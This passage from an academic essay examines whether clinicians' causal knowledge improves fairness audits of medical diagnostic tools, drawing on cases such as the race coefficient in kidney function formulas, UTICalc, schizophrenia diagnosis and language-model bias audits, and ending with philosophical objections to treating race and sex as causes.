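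### A study that would settle the question

None of this work holds a diagnostic tool fixed and varies only the graph. A decisive study would take one tool and one large set of patients and have several panels of clinicians independently draw the causal graph. It would also include the Standard Fairness Model and graphs from a discovery algorithm and a language model, then estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects under each graph by the same method. The researchers would define what counts as a different verdict, such as a change in an effect's sign or a different choice of remedy, before seeing any results.

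Anyone comparing the graphs would also need to know how much the estimates vary by chance, which they could measure by re-estimating the effects under a single graph on many random resamples of the patients. If estimates varied no more between graphs than between resamples, an auditor could use the cheapest graph. If the clinicians' panels agreed with one another but not with the template or the algorithm, clinical input would change the result. If the panels disagreed with one another as much as with the template and the algorithm, an auditor would have reason not to trust any single panel.

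In the heart failure study, the standard deviation would have to fall from 39 points to about 5 to detect a change of 10 points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, as sampling error usually does, that would mean increasing the number of patients from 299 to roughly 18,000, which large hospitals have.

More data with the same labels would not resolve the chest X-ray dispute. Bernhardt and colleagues call for better-curated data sets and simulations. The most useful addition would be a fresh, independent diagnosis for a random sample from each group. If 10% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another were wrongly labelled "no finding", checking about 200 ill patients from each group would reveal the difference four times out of five. Radiologists could reread the X-rays without knowing the patient's race, which people cannot tell from the image, but they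 would still miss any disease that the X-ray does not show. A CT scan taken soon after the X-ray would catch more, but doctors order CT scans more readily for some patients than others, so the researchers would have to scan patients chosen at random.

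## Whether clinicians' causal knowledge makes an audit more valid

An audit is valid if it measures unfairness and not something else, such as a real difference in disease, a faulty label or chance. Clinicians could make audits more valid because they know how a disease behaves in different patients. For example, a cardiologist can stop an auditor from treating women's lower troponin as a fault in the blood test. But clinicians also write the diagnoses that the audit examines, so asking them to explain a gap between groups may mean asking them to judge their own work. A psychiatrist who misreads Black patients' symptoms will probably also misunderstand why their diagnoses differ from other patients'.

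Doctors have recently removed race from two widely used formulas, one for kidney function and one for urinary tract infection in children. Specialists had put race into both, so the formulas are evidence of how reliable clinicians' causal beliefs about race have been.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine in the blood. Muscle produces creatinine, so a high level can result from weak kidneys or from having more muscle.

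When researchers fitted formulas to people whose GFR they had measured, Black participants had a higher GFR than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The researchers corrected for this with a race coefficient, which raised Black patients' estimated GFR (eGFR) by 21.2% in an older formula and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* explains that researchers suggested Black people have more muscle. The formula contained no measure of muscle, so race stood in for it. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the developers of the 2009 formula chose race, creatinine, age and sex by stepwise regression, which keeps the variables that help to predict measured GFR.

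NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney research institute, gives the 2009 formula. For a woman whose creatinine level S is above 0.7 mg/dl, it is

eGFR = 141 × (S / 0.7)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 × 1.159 [if Black]

For a woman aged 55 with a creatinine level of 2.8, the result without the race factor is 141 × 0.187 × 0.680 × 1.018, or about 18. If her record lists her as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.

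In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended dropping race, and ADLM's *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that it asked all US laboratories to switch immediately. The formula's developers had refitted it to the same data without a race term, as Tufts Medicine's *estimating equations* describes. The version in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives the same woman

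eGFR = 142 × (2.8 / 0.7)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^55 × 1.012 ≈ 19

| | 2009 formula, recorded as Black | 2009 formula, not recorded as Black | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Low enough to start building up waiting time for a transplant (20 or below) | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2009 formula gave a Black woman an eGFR about three points higher than that of a white woman with identical blood tests. If both women's eGFR fell by three points a year, the Black woman would have reached the transplant threshold about a year later.

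The coefficient also affected who counted as ill. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting the coefficient from the 2009 formula would raise the share of Black adults below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people. The belief about muscle behind the coefficient could therefore decide whether a diagnostic tool passes an audit. Suppose a tool flags exactly the Black adults whom the 2009 formula puts below 60. Its sensitivity is 100% against labels made with the coefficient, but 56% (5.8/10.4) against labels made without it.

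The labels without the coefficient are not necessarily the right ones. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* compared estimated with measured GFR in an American cohort of people with kidney disease. Among Black participants with an eGFR below 45, the 2009 formula was unbiased, and removing the coefficient would have made it less accurate. An earlier analysis of the same cohort had found the opposite, but it included only people whose measured GFR was low. Some of those people had low readings by chance, which made their estimates look too high. The same overestimate appeared in participants who were not Black, so it was not evidence against the coefficient.

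The 2021 formula divides the error between Black and non-Black patients. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* reports that it underestimates GFR in Black patients by about 4% on average, and *CYSTATIN C* notes that it slightly overestimates GFR in everyone else. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million white and other non-Black American adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease with this formula. European laboratory specialists have kept the 2009 formula but do not report separate values for Black patients.

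Specialists seem to have been right that creatinine relates differently to kidney function in Black Americans on average, but their explanation had less support. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* notes that body composition does not fully explain the difference. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a study in which the difference persisted after researchers allowed for several other influences on creatinine. The same review reports that race made no difference to accuracy when researchers estimated GFR from cystatin C, another protein in the blood. This is good evidence that the difference lies in creatinine rather than the kidneys, and it came from a second test rather than from expertise about race.

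### Race in the calculator for urinary infection

Specialists never had as clear a reason to use race in predicting urinary tract infection. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to count white race in girls and non-Black race in boys as risk factors when deciding whether to test a feverish child. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* objects that no current evidence shows that Black and white children's urinary tracts resist bacteria differently.

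UTICalc, an online calculator from 2018, used race in the same way. It estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary infection, and recommends taking urine by catheter if the chance is at least 2%. The first version used the child's age, temperature, sex and circumcision status, whether the fever had another likely source, and whether the child was Black. A 2020 version kept race but alerted the doctor whenever race had determined the result.

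*Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the figure was 4.84, so poor methods probably don't explain the gap. If a non-Black child has a 4% chance of infection, the pooled ratio implies a chance of about 1.7% for a Black child with the same symptoms. That is under the cut-off, so the calculator would recommend a test only for the non-Black child.

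The 2022 version replaced race with two variables, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours. Its sensitivity (96%) and specificity (35%) were almost the same as before. The new variables do not explain why fewer Black children had infections, and infection history may carry over some of the old bias. The 2011 guideline gave doctors a reason to test fewer Black children, and a child who was not tested in the past has no recorded infection.

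*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the calculator's first version with the 2022 version on children from its test data.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity between Black and non-Black children | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Children recommended for a catheter | 59% | 56% |
| Expected utility (1 is best) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

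Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the fairer predictions did not improve patients' outcomes. But they calculated utility from hospital charges. They counted a missed infection as the cost of a second emergency visit ($900) and a course of antibiotics ($4), and left out pain and kidney scarring. So the result is weak evidence about the children's health. Smith, who reviewed the 2022 paper for emergency doctors, quotes its prediction that removing race would mean 18% more testing of Black children without finding more infections. If that is right, the change replaced one possible unfairness (missed infections) with another (needless catheters).

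### What medical trainees believe about race

Other doctors could check the reasons for these formulas because the specialists had published them, but doctors don't publish the beliefs they rely on when treating patients. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, asked 222 white American medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) about 15 supposed biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of which were false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true.

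| Share who thought the statement at least possibly true | First-year students | Second-year | Third-year | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Black people's blood clots more quickly | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

The trainees also read two invented cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a white patient. Trainees who held more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's on a scale of 0 to 10, and they chose the correct pain relief less often for the Black patient, by 15 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues based the correct choice on the answers of ten experienced physicians, most of whom would have prescribed a narcotic in both cases. Trainees with few false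 beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher and chose correctly equally often for both patients.

People often overstate these results. A later review, *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, says the trainees were more likely to believe that Black patients had smaller brains, but only about 1% of them did. The figure of one half includes everyone who ticked "possibly true" for even one false statement, and on average trainees accepted 12% of the false statements. The sample included only 28 residents and no senior doctors. In two of the alternative statistical models, the treatment result fell just short of significance (p = 0.061 and 0.054).

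The link between belief and treatment is also less direct than it seems. Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, analysed the non-white trainees from the same survey. These trainees accepted the false statements about as often as white trainees did (42% thought Black people's skin was thicker, against 34%), but their beliefs did not predict biased ratings or treatment. Their group was half the size of the white group, so the analysis could have missed a weak link, but the difference in the link between the two groups was statistically significant. Non-white trainees may not use these beliefs when treating patients, or may correct for them.

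That is less reassuring for an audit than for a patient, because an auditor who asks for a causal graph is asking what doctors believe. A doctor who never acts on the belief could still draw the arrow. If 25% of specialists held the residents' belief about skin, a panel of nine would very likely include at least one who did. A majority vote on each arrow would usually keep the belief out of the graph, as in the earlier example of eight clinicians and a blood test, unless the panel's members tended to share it.

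### Schizophrenia in Black patients

In schizophrenia, clinicians' judgement affects the outcome as well as the causal graph. No blood test can confirm the diagnosis, which rests on what patients say and how the clinician interprets it. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck pooled American studies in 2018 and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high for Black people as for white people. Structured interviews, in which the clinician asks every patient the same questions, did not significantly reduce the gap.

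If Black and white patients still receive schizophrenia diagnoses at different rates when clinicians use structured interviews, the difference could be real, or clinicians could be interpreting the same answers differently. A 2019 study by Gara and colleagues suggests that at least some patients are misdiagnosed. Among people with a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia at one American clinic, Black patients were more likely than white patients to screen positive for major depression. Severe depression can cause hallucinations and delusions, and a clinician who gives these more weight than the low mood may diagnose schizophrenia instead.

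An audit based on such records could recommend the wrong correction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Black patients and 300 of 1,000 white patients with psychosis have schizophrenia, and clinicians also gave the diagnosis to 100 Black patients who have severe depression. A perfect tool flags 300 patients in each group. Measured against the records, its sensitivity is 100% for white patients and 75% for Black patients, so it seems to miss schizophrenia in Black people. An auditor who lowered the cut-off for Black patients to close this gap would bring back the overdiagnosis.

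Only someone who suspects the records are wrong can avoid this, and psychiatrists are the people most likely to know the research on misdiagnosis. But those who made the diagnoses are less likely to doubt their own records. So an auditor has reason to recruit clinicians from outside the hospital that supplied the data, and to ask them about published evidence of misdiagnosis before asking what they think causes the gap.

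### What an auditor would lose without clinicians

An auditor working without clinicians also has beliefs about race, which may be less accurate than the clinicians' beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues gave the same 15 statements to 92 white Americans without medical training. About 73% of them accepted at least one false statement, compared with half the medical trainees, and on average they accepted 22% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees. The sample came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so data scientists may differ from it, but their training would not correct a false belief about racial differences in skin thickness. Among the medical trainees, third-year students and residents accepted fewer false statements than first-year students, which is consistent with clinical training correcting some false beliefs.

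Clinicians also notice things that a tool does not record. In *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026) tested the race-free UTICalc on 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had a urinary tract infection. The doctors made their own decisions, and the researchers later calculated what the tool would have recommended.

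| | Children tested | Infections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1,157 | 2 |
| UTICalc, cut-off of 2% | 1,719 | 4 |
| UTICalc, cut-off of 5% | 731 | 20 |

The doctors ordered a third fewer tests than the tool at its 2% cut-off and still missed fewer infections. But this comparison favours the doctors, because the researchers could learn of missed infections in untested children only by asking the parents a few days later, and 22% of those parents did not reply. A missed infection that cleared up by itself would not count against the doctors, while any infection they found that the tool would have missed counted against the tool. The doctors' advantage is probably real, because the gap in testing is so large, but 98% likely overstates their sensitivity.

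Clinicians can also suggest explanations for an auditor to test. For example, chest X-ray models often perform differently for men and women, and a doctor might suggest that breast tissue hides part of the lungs and makes women's images harder to read. If so, the gap would come from a limit of the X-ray, as with the presentation disparities described earlier, and retraining the model on different patients would do little to close it.

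In *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested whether breasts explain why models perform differently for men and women. They trained models on different proportions of men and women from two large public collections, and then cropped the breasts out of the images. Cropping did not remove the performance gaps. Which sex the models served better also varied between the collections, which is hard to explain by anatomy, since the same anatomical differences are present in both. They concluded that the gaps came mainly from something specific to each collection.

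The cropping test also removes the part of the lung behind the breast and any disease there, so the variation between collections is stronger evidence. An auditor who had accepted the breast tissue explanation because it was anatomically plausible would have excused a gap that better data might close. But without the explanation, nobody would have had a reason to crop the images.

### Which errors matter to psychiatric clinicians

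Clinicians also know what happens to a patient after a tool raises an alarm, which helps an auditor choose a measure that tracks the harm. For *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health* (2024), Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues interviewed six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists about two tools that read clinical notes. One predicts whether a psychiatric inpatient will become violent in the next four weeks, and the other recognises signs of depression. Six clinicians answered questions about the violence tool and five about the depression tool, including three who answered about both.

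The clinicians considered four measures of whether a tool treats men and women equally. They rated how important each one was, then chose between pairs of hypothetical models that each satisfied a different measure.

| Measure | Requirement | Violence: rated important | Violence: rank | Depression: rated important | Depression: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive equality | Equal false alarm rates | 6 of 6 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 3 |
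| Equal accuracy | Equal F1 scores | 3 of 6 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal sensitivity | 4 of 6 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Counterfactual token fairness | Same output if "he" becomes "she" in the notes | 0 of 6 | 4 | 5 of 5 | 4 |

The rankings differed because the tools have different uses. The interviewers said that a warning of violence might lead staff to restrict a patient's social activities or prescribe medication, so a false alarm would harm the patient. The depression tool would only alert the clinician, so missing an ill patient mattered more.

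The violence model, trained on records from a Dutch hospital, raised false alarms for women 0.45 times as often as for men. An auditor who compared sensitivity, as is common, would have reported a ratio of 0.68 and might have missed the larger gap. The table shows three of the corrections that Sogancioglu and colleagues then applied. A ratio of 1 means that the rates for men and women are equal, and F1 measures overall accuracy.

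| Model and correction | F1 | False alarm ratio | Sensitivity ratio | Outputs that change with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, none | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 8% |
| Violence, train on notes with pronouns swapped as well | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 3% |
| Violence, give more weight to under-represented cases | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 6% |
| Violence, adjust uncertain predictions | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 7% |
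| Depression, none | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Depression, train on notes with pronouns swapped as well | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Depression, give more weight to under-represented cases | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 2% |
| Depression, adjust uncertain predictions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 3% |

Adjusting uncertain predictions in the depression model made false alarms more equal, but it lowered accuracy and did not significantly improve the sensitivity ratio, which clinicians had ranked first. Sogancioglu and colleagues warn of this harm when developers optimise a less relevant measure, but the harm they found was a loss of two points in F1, and they did not study any patients. All eight clinicians had stressed overall accuracy, and most would not give it up to make the groups more equal. For the same reason, Sogancioglu and colleagues also rejected this correction for the violence model, although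 it made both ratios more equal than any other method did.

Their recommendation for depression is open to the same criticism. They favour swapping the pronouns, which reduced the share of outputs that depend on "he" or "she" to zero. But the clinicians had ranked that measure last for depression. The sensitivity ratio, which mattered most, stayed at 0.79 after the swap, and none of the corrections tried improved it.

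The interviews also show how a clinical judgement can contain an assumption about sex. Some clinicians said that missing more violent men for the sake of fairness would be unacceptable, but that missing more violent women might be tolerable, because men's aggression tends to be more physical. That may be true on average, but the outcome in the data was a staff-reported incident, which could be verbal aggression, and staff who expect men to be dangerous may report a man's shouting more readily than a woman's. Sogancioglu and colleagues treated the reports as correct. Seven of the eight clinicians worked in the Netherlands, and no patients took part.

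### Physicians as the standard of comparison

Some audits measure a tool against clinicians' judgement. In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. One version did not describe the patient's background, and the other 31 added a label such as "Black", "homeless" or "high income" without changing the medical facts. They compared the models' recommendations for the labelled versions with those for the unlabelled version and with a baseline from physicians.

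Comparison with the unlabelled version shows that a label changed the recommendation, without a doctor's input, but the physicians' baseline helps to show which recommendation was wrong. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income, which could mean that they recommended needless scans for rich patients or failed to recommend scans that poor patients needed. For some patients labelled as LGBTQIA+, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the physicians thought appropriate, so the labelled recommendation was clearly the outlier.

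An auditor who changes a patient's race and compares the model's decisions can also mistake noise for bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. So if an auditor changes "white" to "Black" and 9% of decisions change, race may have had no effect.

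The reverse mistake is just as easy. Suppose a model recommends intensive care with probability p₀ for a white patient and p₁ for an otherwise identical Black patient. The expected share of pairs in which the two decisions differ is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

The first two terms are noise, and only the last comes from race. If race lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, the last term is 0.01, and the decisions differ in 50% of pairs, the same share as if both probabilities were 50%. An auditor therefore has to count how many decisions changed in each direction. Omar and colleagues did look at direction, and when they ran 100 cases five times, they found no significant difference between repetitions.

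Physicians are also inconsistent, so a baseline from one reading by one doctor would have the same problem. Even when they agree, they may be wrong. If most emergency doctors underestimate Black patients' pain, a model that does the same will match the baseline. Omar and colleagues' comparison with the unlabelled version partly protects against this because it does not depend on the doctors' opinions about any group.

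The choice of raters can change how much bias an audit finds. In 2024 Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues asked physicians, health equity experts and members of the public to look for bias in a medical language model's answers to health questions. Their paper, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*, reports that members of the public found bias more often than either group of professionals. Physicians may overlook wording that offends or misleads patients, or the public may object to statements that are medically correct. The ratings can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody knew in advance which answers were biased. They still give auditors a reason not to rely on physicians alone. Similarly, the Stanford clinician's failure to think of any racial inequity in a tool does not prove that it has none.

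### Testing audits with and without clinicians

None of these studies ran the same audit with and without clinicians and checked which result was right. To test this, researchers would need data in which they already know the cause of each gap. They could start with patients whose disease status does not depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as the UK Biobank participants with blood tests, and build several versions of the records. In one version they would relabel some ill women as healthy, as Jones and Glocker did with images, so that the gap comes from missed diagnoses. In another they would change how common the disease is in women and leave every label correct. A third would have no gap except by chance.

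Teams of auditors would then receive the records and a diagnostic tool trained on them, without knowing which version they had. Half the teams, chosen at random, would include clinicians who treat the disease. Each team would say whether the tool was unfair and why. If teams without clinicians named the right cause 50% of the time and teams with clinicians 70% of the time, researchers would need about 90 verdicts from each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more if each team judged several versions, because verdicts from the same team are not independent.

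A further set of teams should include clinicians but see the groups only as "A" and "B". Clinicians who know that group A is women can use their knowledge of women's biology, but they can also apply their prejudices. If naming the groups made the clinicians' verdicts more accurate, the benefit of that knowledge would outweigh the harm from prejudice. If it made them less accurate, the auditor should still ask clinicians how the disease works and how the hospital records it, but withhold the groups' names until the clinicians have settled on a causal graph.

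The researchers would have to repeat this for several diseases, because the answer may differ between them. Sex in heart disease is a favourable case for clinicians, who know a good deal about troponin, while race in schizophrenia is an unfavourable one. The Perth specialists disagreed about how readily some bacteria cause infection, which suggests that panels judging the same disease will also reach different verdicts, so each arm needs many small panels rather than one large one.

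## What medical knowledge cannot settle: what race and sex are, and which causes of a gap are unfair

Even if clinicians could correctly identify every cause of a gap between two groups of patients, the auditor would still have to decide which of those causes make the gap unfair. If Black patients get fewer scans because fewer of them have insurance, doctors can establish from records that insurance affects who gets a scan, but not whether the hospital ought to do anything about it.

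Some philosophers and legal scholars also object to the causal graph itself. An arrow from race to insurance treats race as a cause, and these critics doubt that race and sex can be causes in the way a graph requires. Evidence can show whether a path exists, but whether the path is permissible is a moral and legal judgement, and whether a path can sensibly start at race depends on what race is.

### Which differences count as disparities

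*Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, influentially defined a disparity in health care as a racial or ethnic difference in quality that does not come from clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. On this definition, a hospital has no disparity if it scans more people in one group because more of them have heart disease, or fewer because more of them turn the scan down.

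The report's definition also excludes differences due to "access-related factors" such as insurance, because Congress had asked about differences that access to care could not explain. Later researchers often omit this exclusion. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) defines disparities as differences in services that do not come from health needs or preferences, so a gap in scans caused by lack of insurance counts as a disparity under its definition but not under the report's.

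Preferences are hard to classify under either version. A patient who declines a biopsy because an earlier doctor dismissed her pain has expressed a preference, but poor care helped form it.

Jackson calls a variable "allowable" if differences that come from it are fair, so that an analyst should adjust for it when measuring a disparity. In simplified form, for a service such as a scan,

Disparity = Σₐ [P(Y = 1 | white, a) − P(Y = 1 | Black, a)] × P(a)

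where Y = 1 means that the patient got the scan, a is a combination of values of the allowable variables, and P(a) is how common that combination is among all the patients. The analyst compares white and Black patients who are alike in the allowable variables, then averages the differences. Any gap that runs through other variables stays in the total.

### One graph, four verdicts

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors decide which patients with a suspected disease get a confirmatory scan. They scan 40% of uninsured patients who arrive late. Insurance adds 20 percentage points, and arriving early, when the scan can still guide treatment, adds 30. Doctors apply the same rates to patients of every race.

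Among white patients, 90% have insurance and 80% arrive early, compared with 60% and 50% of Black patients. Insured patients are no more likely than others to arrive early. The hospital therefore scans 82% of white patients (40 + 18 for insurance + 24 for early arrival) and 67% of Black patients (40 + 12 + 15). Insurance accounts for 6 points of the 15-point gap and arrival time for the other 9. Race has no direct effect.

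| Allowable variables | Disparity | Who might choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance and arrival time | 0 points | Someone applying the 2003 wording |
| Arrival time only | 6 points | Someone who counts arrival time as clinical status and insurance as irrelevant to care |
| Insurance only | 9 points | Someone who thinks paying for care is a private matter but blames the health system for delays |
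| Neither | 15 points | A public health agency responsible for access to care |

Everyone in the table accepts the same arrows and numbers, but their choices about which variables are allowable lead to different remedies for a tool trained on these decisions. If both variables are allowable, the developer has nothing to correct. If only arrival time is allowable, the developer should stop the tool from using insurance or any proxy for it. If neither is allowable, changing the tool is not enough, because a scan ordered too late to guide treatment does little good. Somebody would also have to help patients reach the hospital sooner.

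In practice, people without insurance often put off seeking care, so part of the effect of insurance comes through arrival time. An auditor who adjusts for arrival time removes that part. A clinician can tell the auditor that insurance affects arrival time, but the auditor still has to decide whether a delay caused by lack of insurance counts as clinical status or as lack of access.

### Age, earlier illness and the purpose of an audit

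Even adjusting for age, which most analysts do without discussion, involves a judgement. Jackson's example is high blood pressure in the United States, where Black patients are typically younger than white patients and older patients' blood pressure is harder to control. Suppose treatment fails in 30% of white patients under 60 and 50% of older ones, and in 35% and 55% of Black patients in the same age groups. If 40% of the white patients and 70% of the Black patients are under 60, the overall failure rates are 42% for white patients and 41% for Black patients. Black patients do worse in both age groups but appear to do slightly better without the age adjustment.

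Jackson would therefore adjust for age here. But he thinks an analyst could reasonably leave earlier illnesses such as diabetes unadjusted, because greater barriers to care lead to more chronic disease among Black patients, and a health system can respond to that disease. He suggests leaving innate characteristics unadjusted only where they put the marginalised group at a disadvantage, since otherwise they could hide an unjust difference. This rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing harm, but it makes the choice of adjustments depend on which way they move the result, so an auditor who follows it should commit to it before calculating any gaps.

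Which causes count as unfair also depends on the purpose of the audit. If a regulator ranks clinics by their results without adjusting for earlier illness, clinics with many sick patients will score badly and may start to avoid such patients. Jackson advises treating earlier illness as allowable in such a ranking. It could be non-allowable in a study of the national health system, which had years to prevent it.

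Jackson also allows one study to use two sets of allowable variables. He imagines following patients for six months after a first visit and asking how the racial gap in blood pressure control would change if doctors' treatment decisions were equitable. The analyst could adjust the gap for age and sex only. As well as age and sex, the hypothetical treatment decisions should depend on diabetes and initial blood pressure, because a good doctor would consider them, but not on education or insurance. Clinicians are well placed to choose the second of these sets, because they can say what a good doctor would consider.

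### Two experts and a credit model

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, asked two experts to choose the direct causes of an outcome and to label each causal arrow admissible or inadmissible. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

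This fits the idea that people agree more readily about causes than about fairness, but it is very weak evidence because the study concerned consumer credit, used synthetic applicants, and had only two experts. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not say how many arrows the experts rated. If they rated 20, with yes and no about equally common, two disagreements would give an alpha of about 0.8 and three would give about 0.7, so one arrow could account for the whole difference.

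The simulations by Kareem and Çeliktaş are more informative. They measure a "causal harm rate", the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along inadmissible paths only. In one version of the data, gender affected the outcome only through applicants' debts and credit scores. When those paths were labelled admissible, the harm rate was zero. Counterfactual fairness, which counts admissible paths too, gave 0.06 on the same data, just over their compliance limit of 0.05. So whether the lender passed could depend entirely on which paths were labelled admissible.

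Leaving out an arrow had a larger effect. In data with direct discrimination built in, the harm rate was 0.43 with the correct graph and 0.01 with a graph that lacked the direct arrow.

Kareem and Çeliktaş would make institutions publish their graph and labels before using a model, with a digital signature that exposes later changes. This would stop a lender from inventing an excuse after an audit, but a lender could still choose generous labels at the start. The two experts settled their disagreements about the graph's arrows by consulting regulators' guidance and earlier work on causal fairness, so those decisions rested on other people's judgements.

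### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. Calculating a direct effect depends on this assumption, because the analyst changes a patient's sex while holding the mediators fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the assumption fails for social categories.

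Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, whereas arrows from "Catholic" to them in a causal diagram would represent them as its effects. With those arrows, modularity would imply that the category "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects even if every Catholic gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the relation between Catholicism and Mass constitutive, like the relation between water and its hydrogen atoms. A thing and its parts exist together, unlike a cause and its effect, which occur in sequence.

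Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted but the gap disappeared within departments. People usually treat choice of department as a mediator, as in the university example earlier. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, sex would mean something else, so how women would fare in that world tells us little about whether admissions are discriminatory in ours.

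A medical version might involve a society where people think of heart attacks as a man's illness. Women with chest pain arrive late because they do not suspect a heart attack, and doctors are slow to suspect one for the same reason. A causal graph would have one arrow from sex to arrival time and another from sex to the doctor's judgement, as if someone could remove one without changing the other. But if people stopped believing this, both would change. Because the whole society shares the belief, it does not vary between patients and will not appear as a variable in their records.

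Like Lippert-Rasmussen, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that discrimination depends on a trait's place in society. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes is merely irrational, while rejecting them for being women repeats a pattern found across many parts of life. On this view, splitting direct from indirect effects separates sex from the things that make sex discrimination objectionable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a category, to help people debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

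This objection does not apply to much of medicine. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish physical sex features, such as hormones and chromosomes, from sex as a social status, and an arrow from physical sex to troponin is an ordinary causal claim. Using one column called "sex" for both causes the difficulty. An auditor could instead draw separate variables for physical sex, which affects the blood test, and social status, which affects the doctor. For some transgender patients the two differ, and the hospital record may contain only one.

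Whether modularity is a reasonable approximation also depends on the size of the change. It is reasonable if one hospital trains its doctors to take women's chest pain more seriously, because beliefs about heart attacks in the wider society will barely change and women will arrive about as late as before. A national campaign could change both arrows, and estimates from old records would then be a poor guide to its results. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can vary without changing the category, but give no method for deciding which features make up a category, so an auditor persuaded by them would not know which arrows to remove.

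### Three views of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for counterfactual fairness to make sense. They consider three views:

- Biological essentialism holds that races are natural groups whose members share inherited physical features.
- Racial scepticism holds that races do not exist.
- Social constructivism holds that history and power created races, and that the concept is still useful for fighting injustice.

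Counterfactual fairness requires an analyst to imagine the same person with a different race. A sceptic about race thinks there is nothing to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that, for a constructivist, race is bound up with a social purpose and arguably cannot vary apart from it. The remaining view is biological essentialism, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

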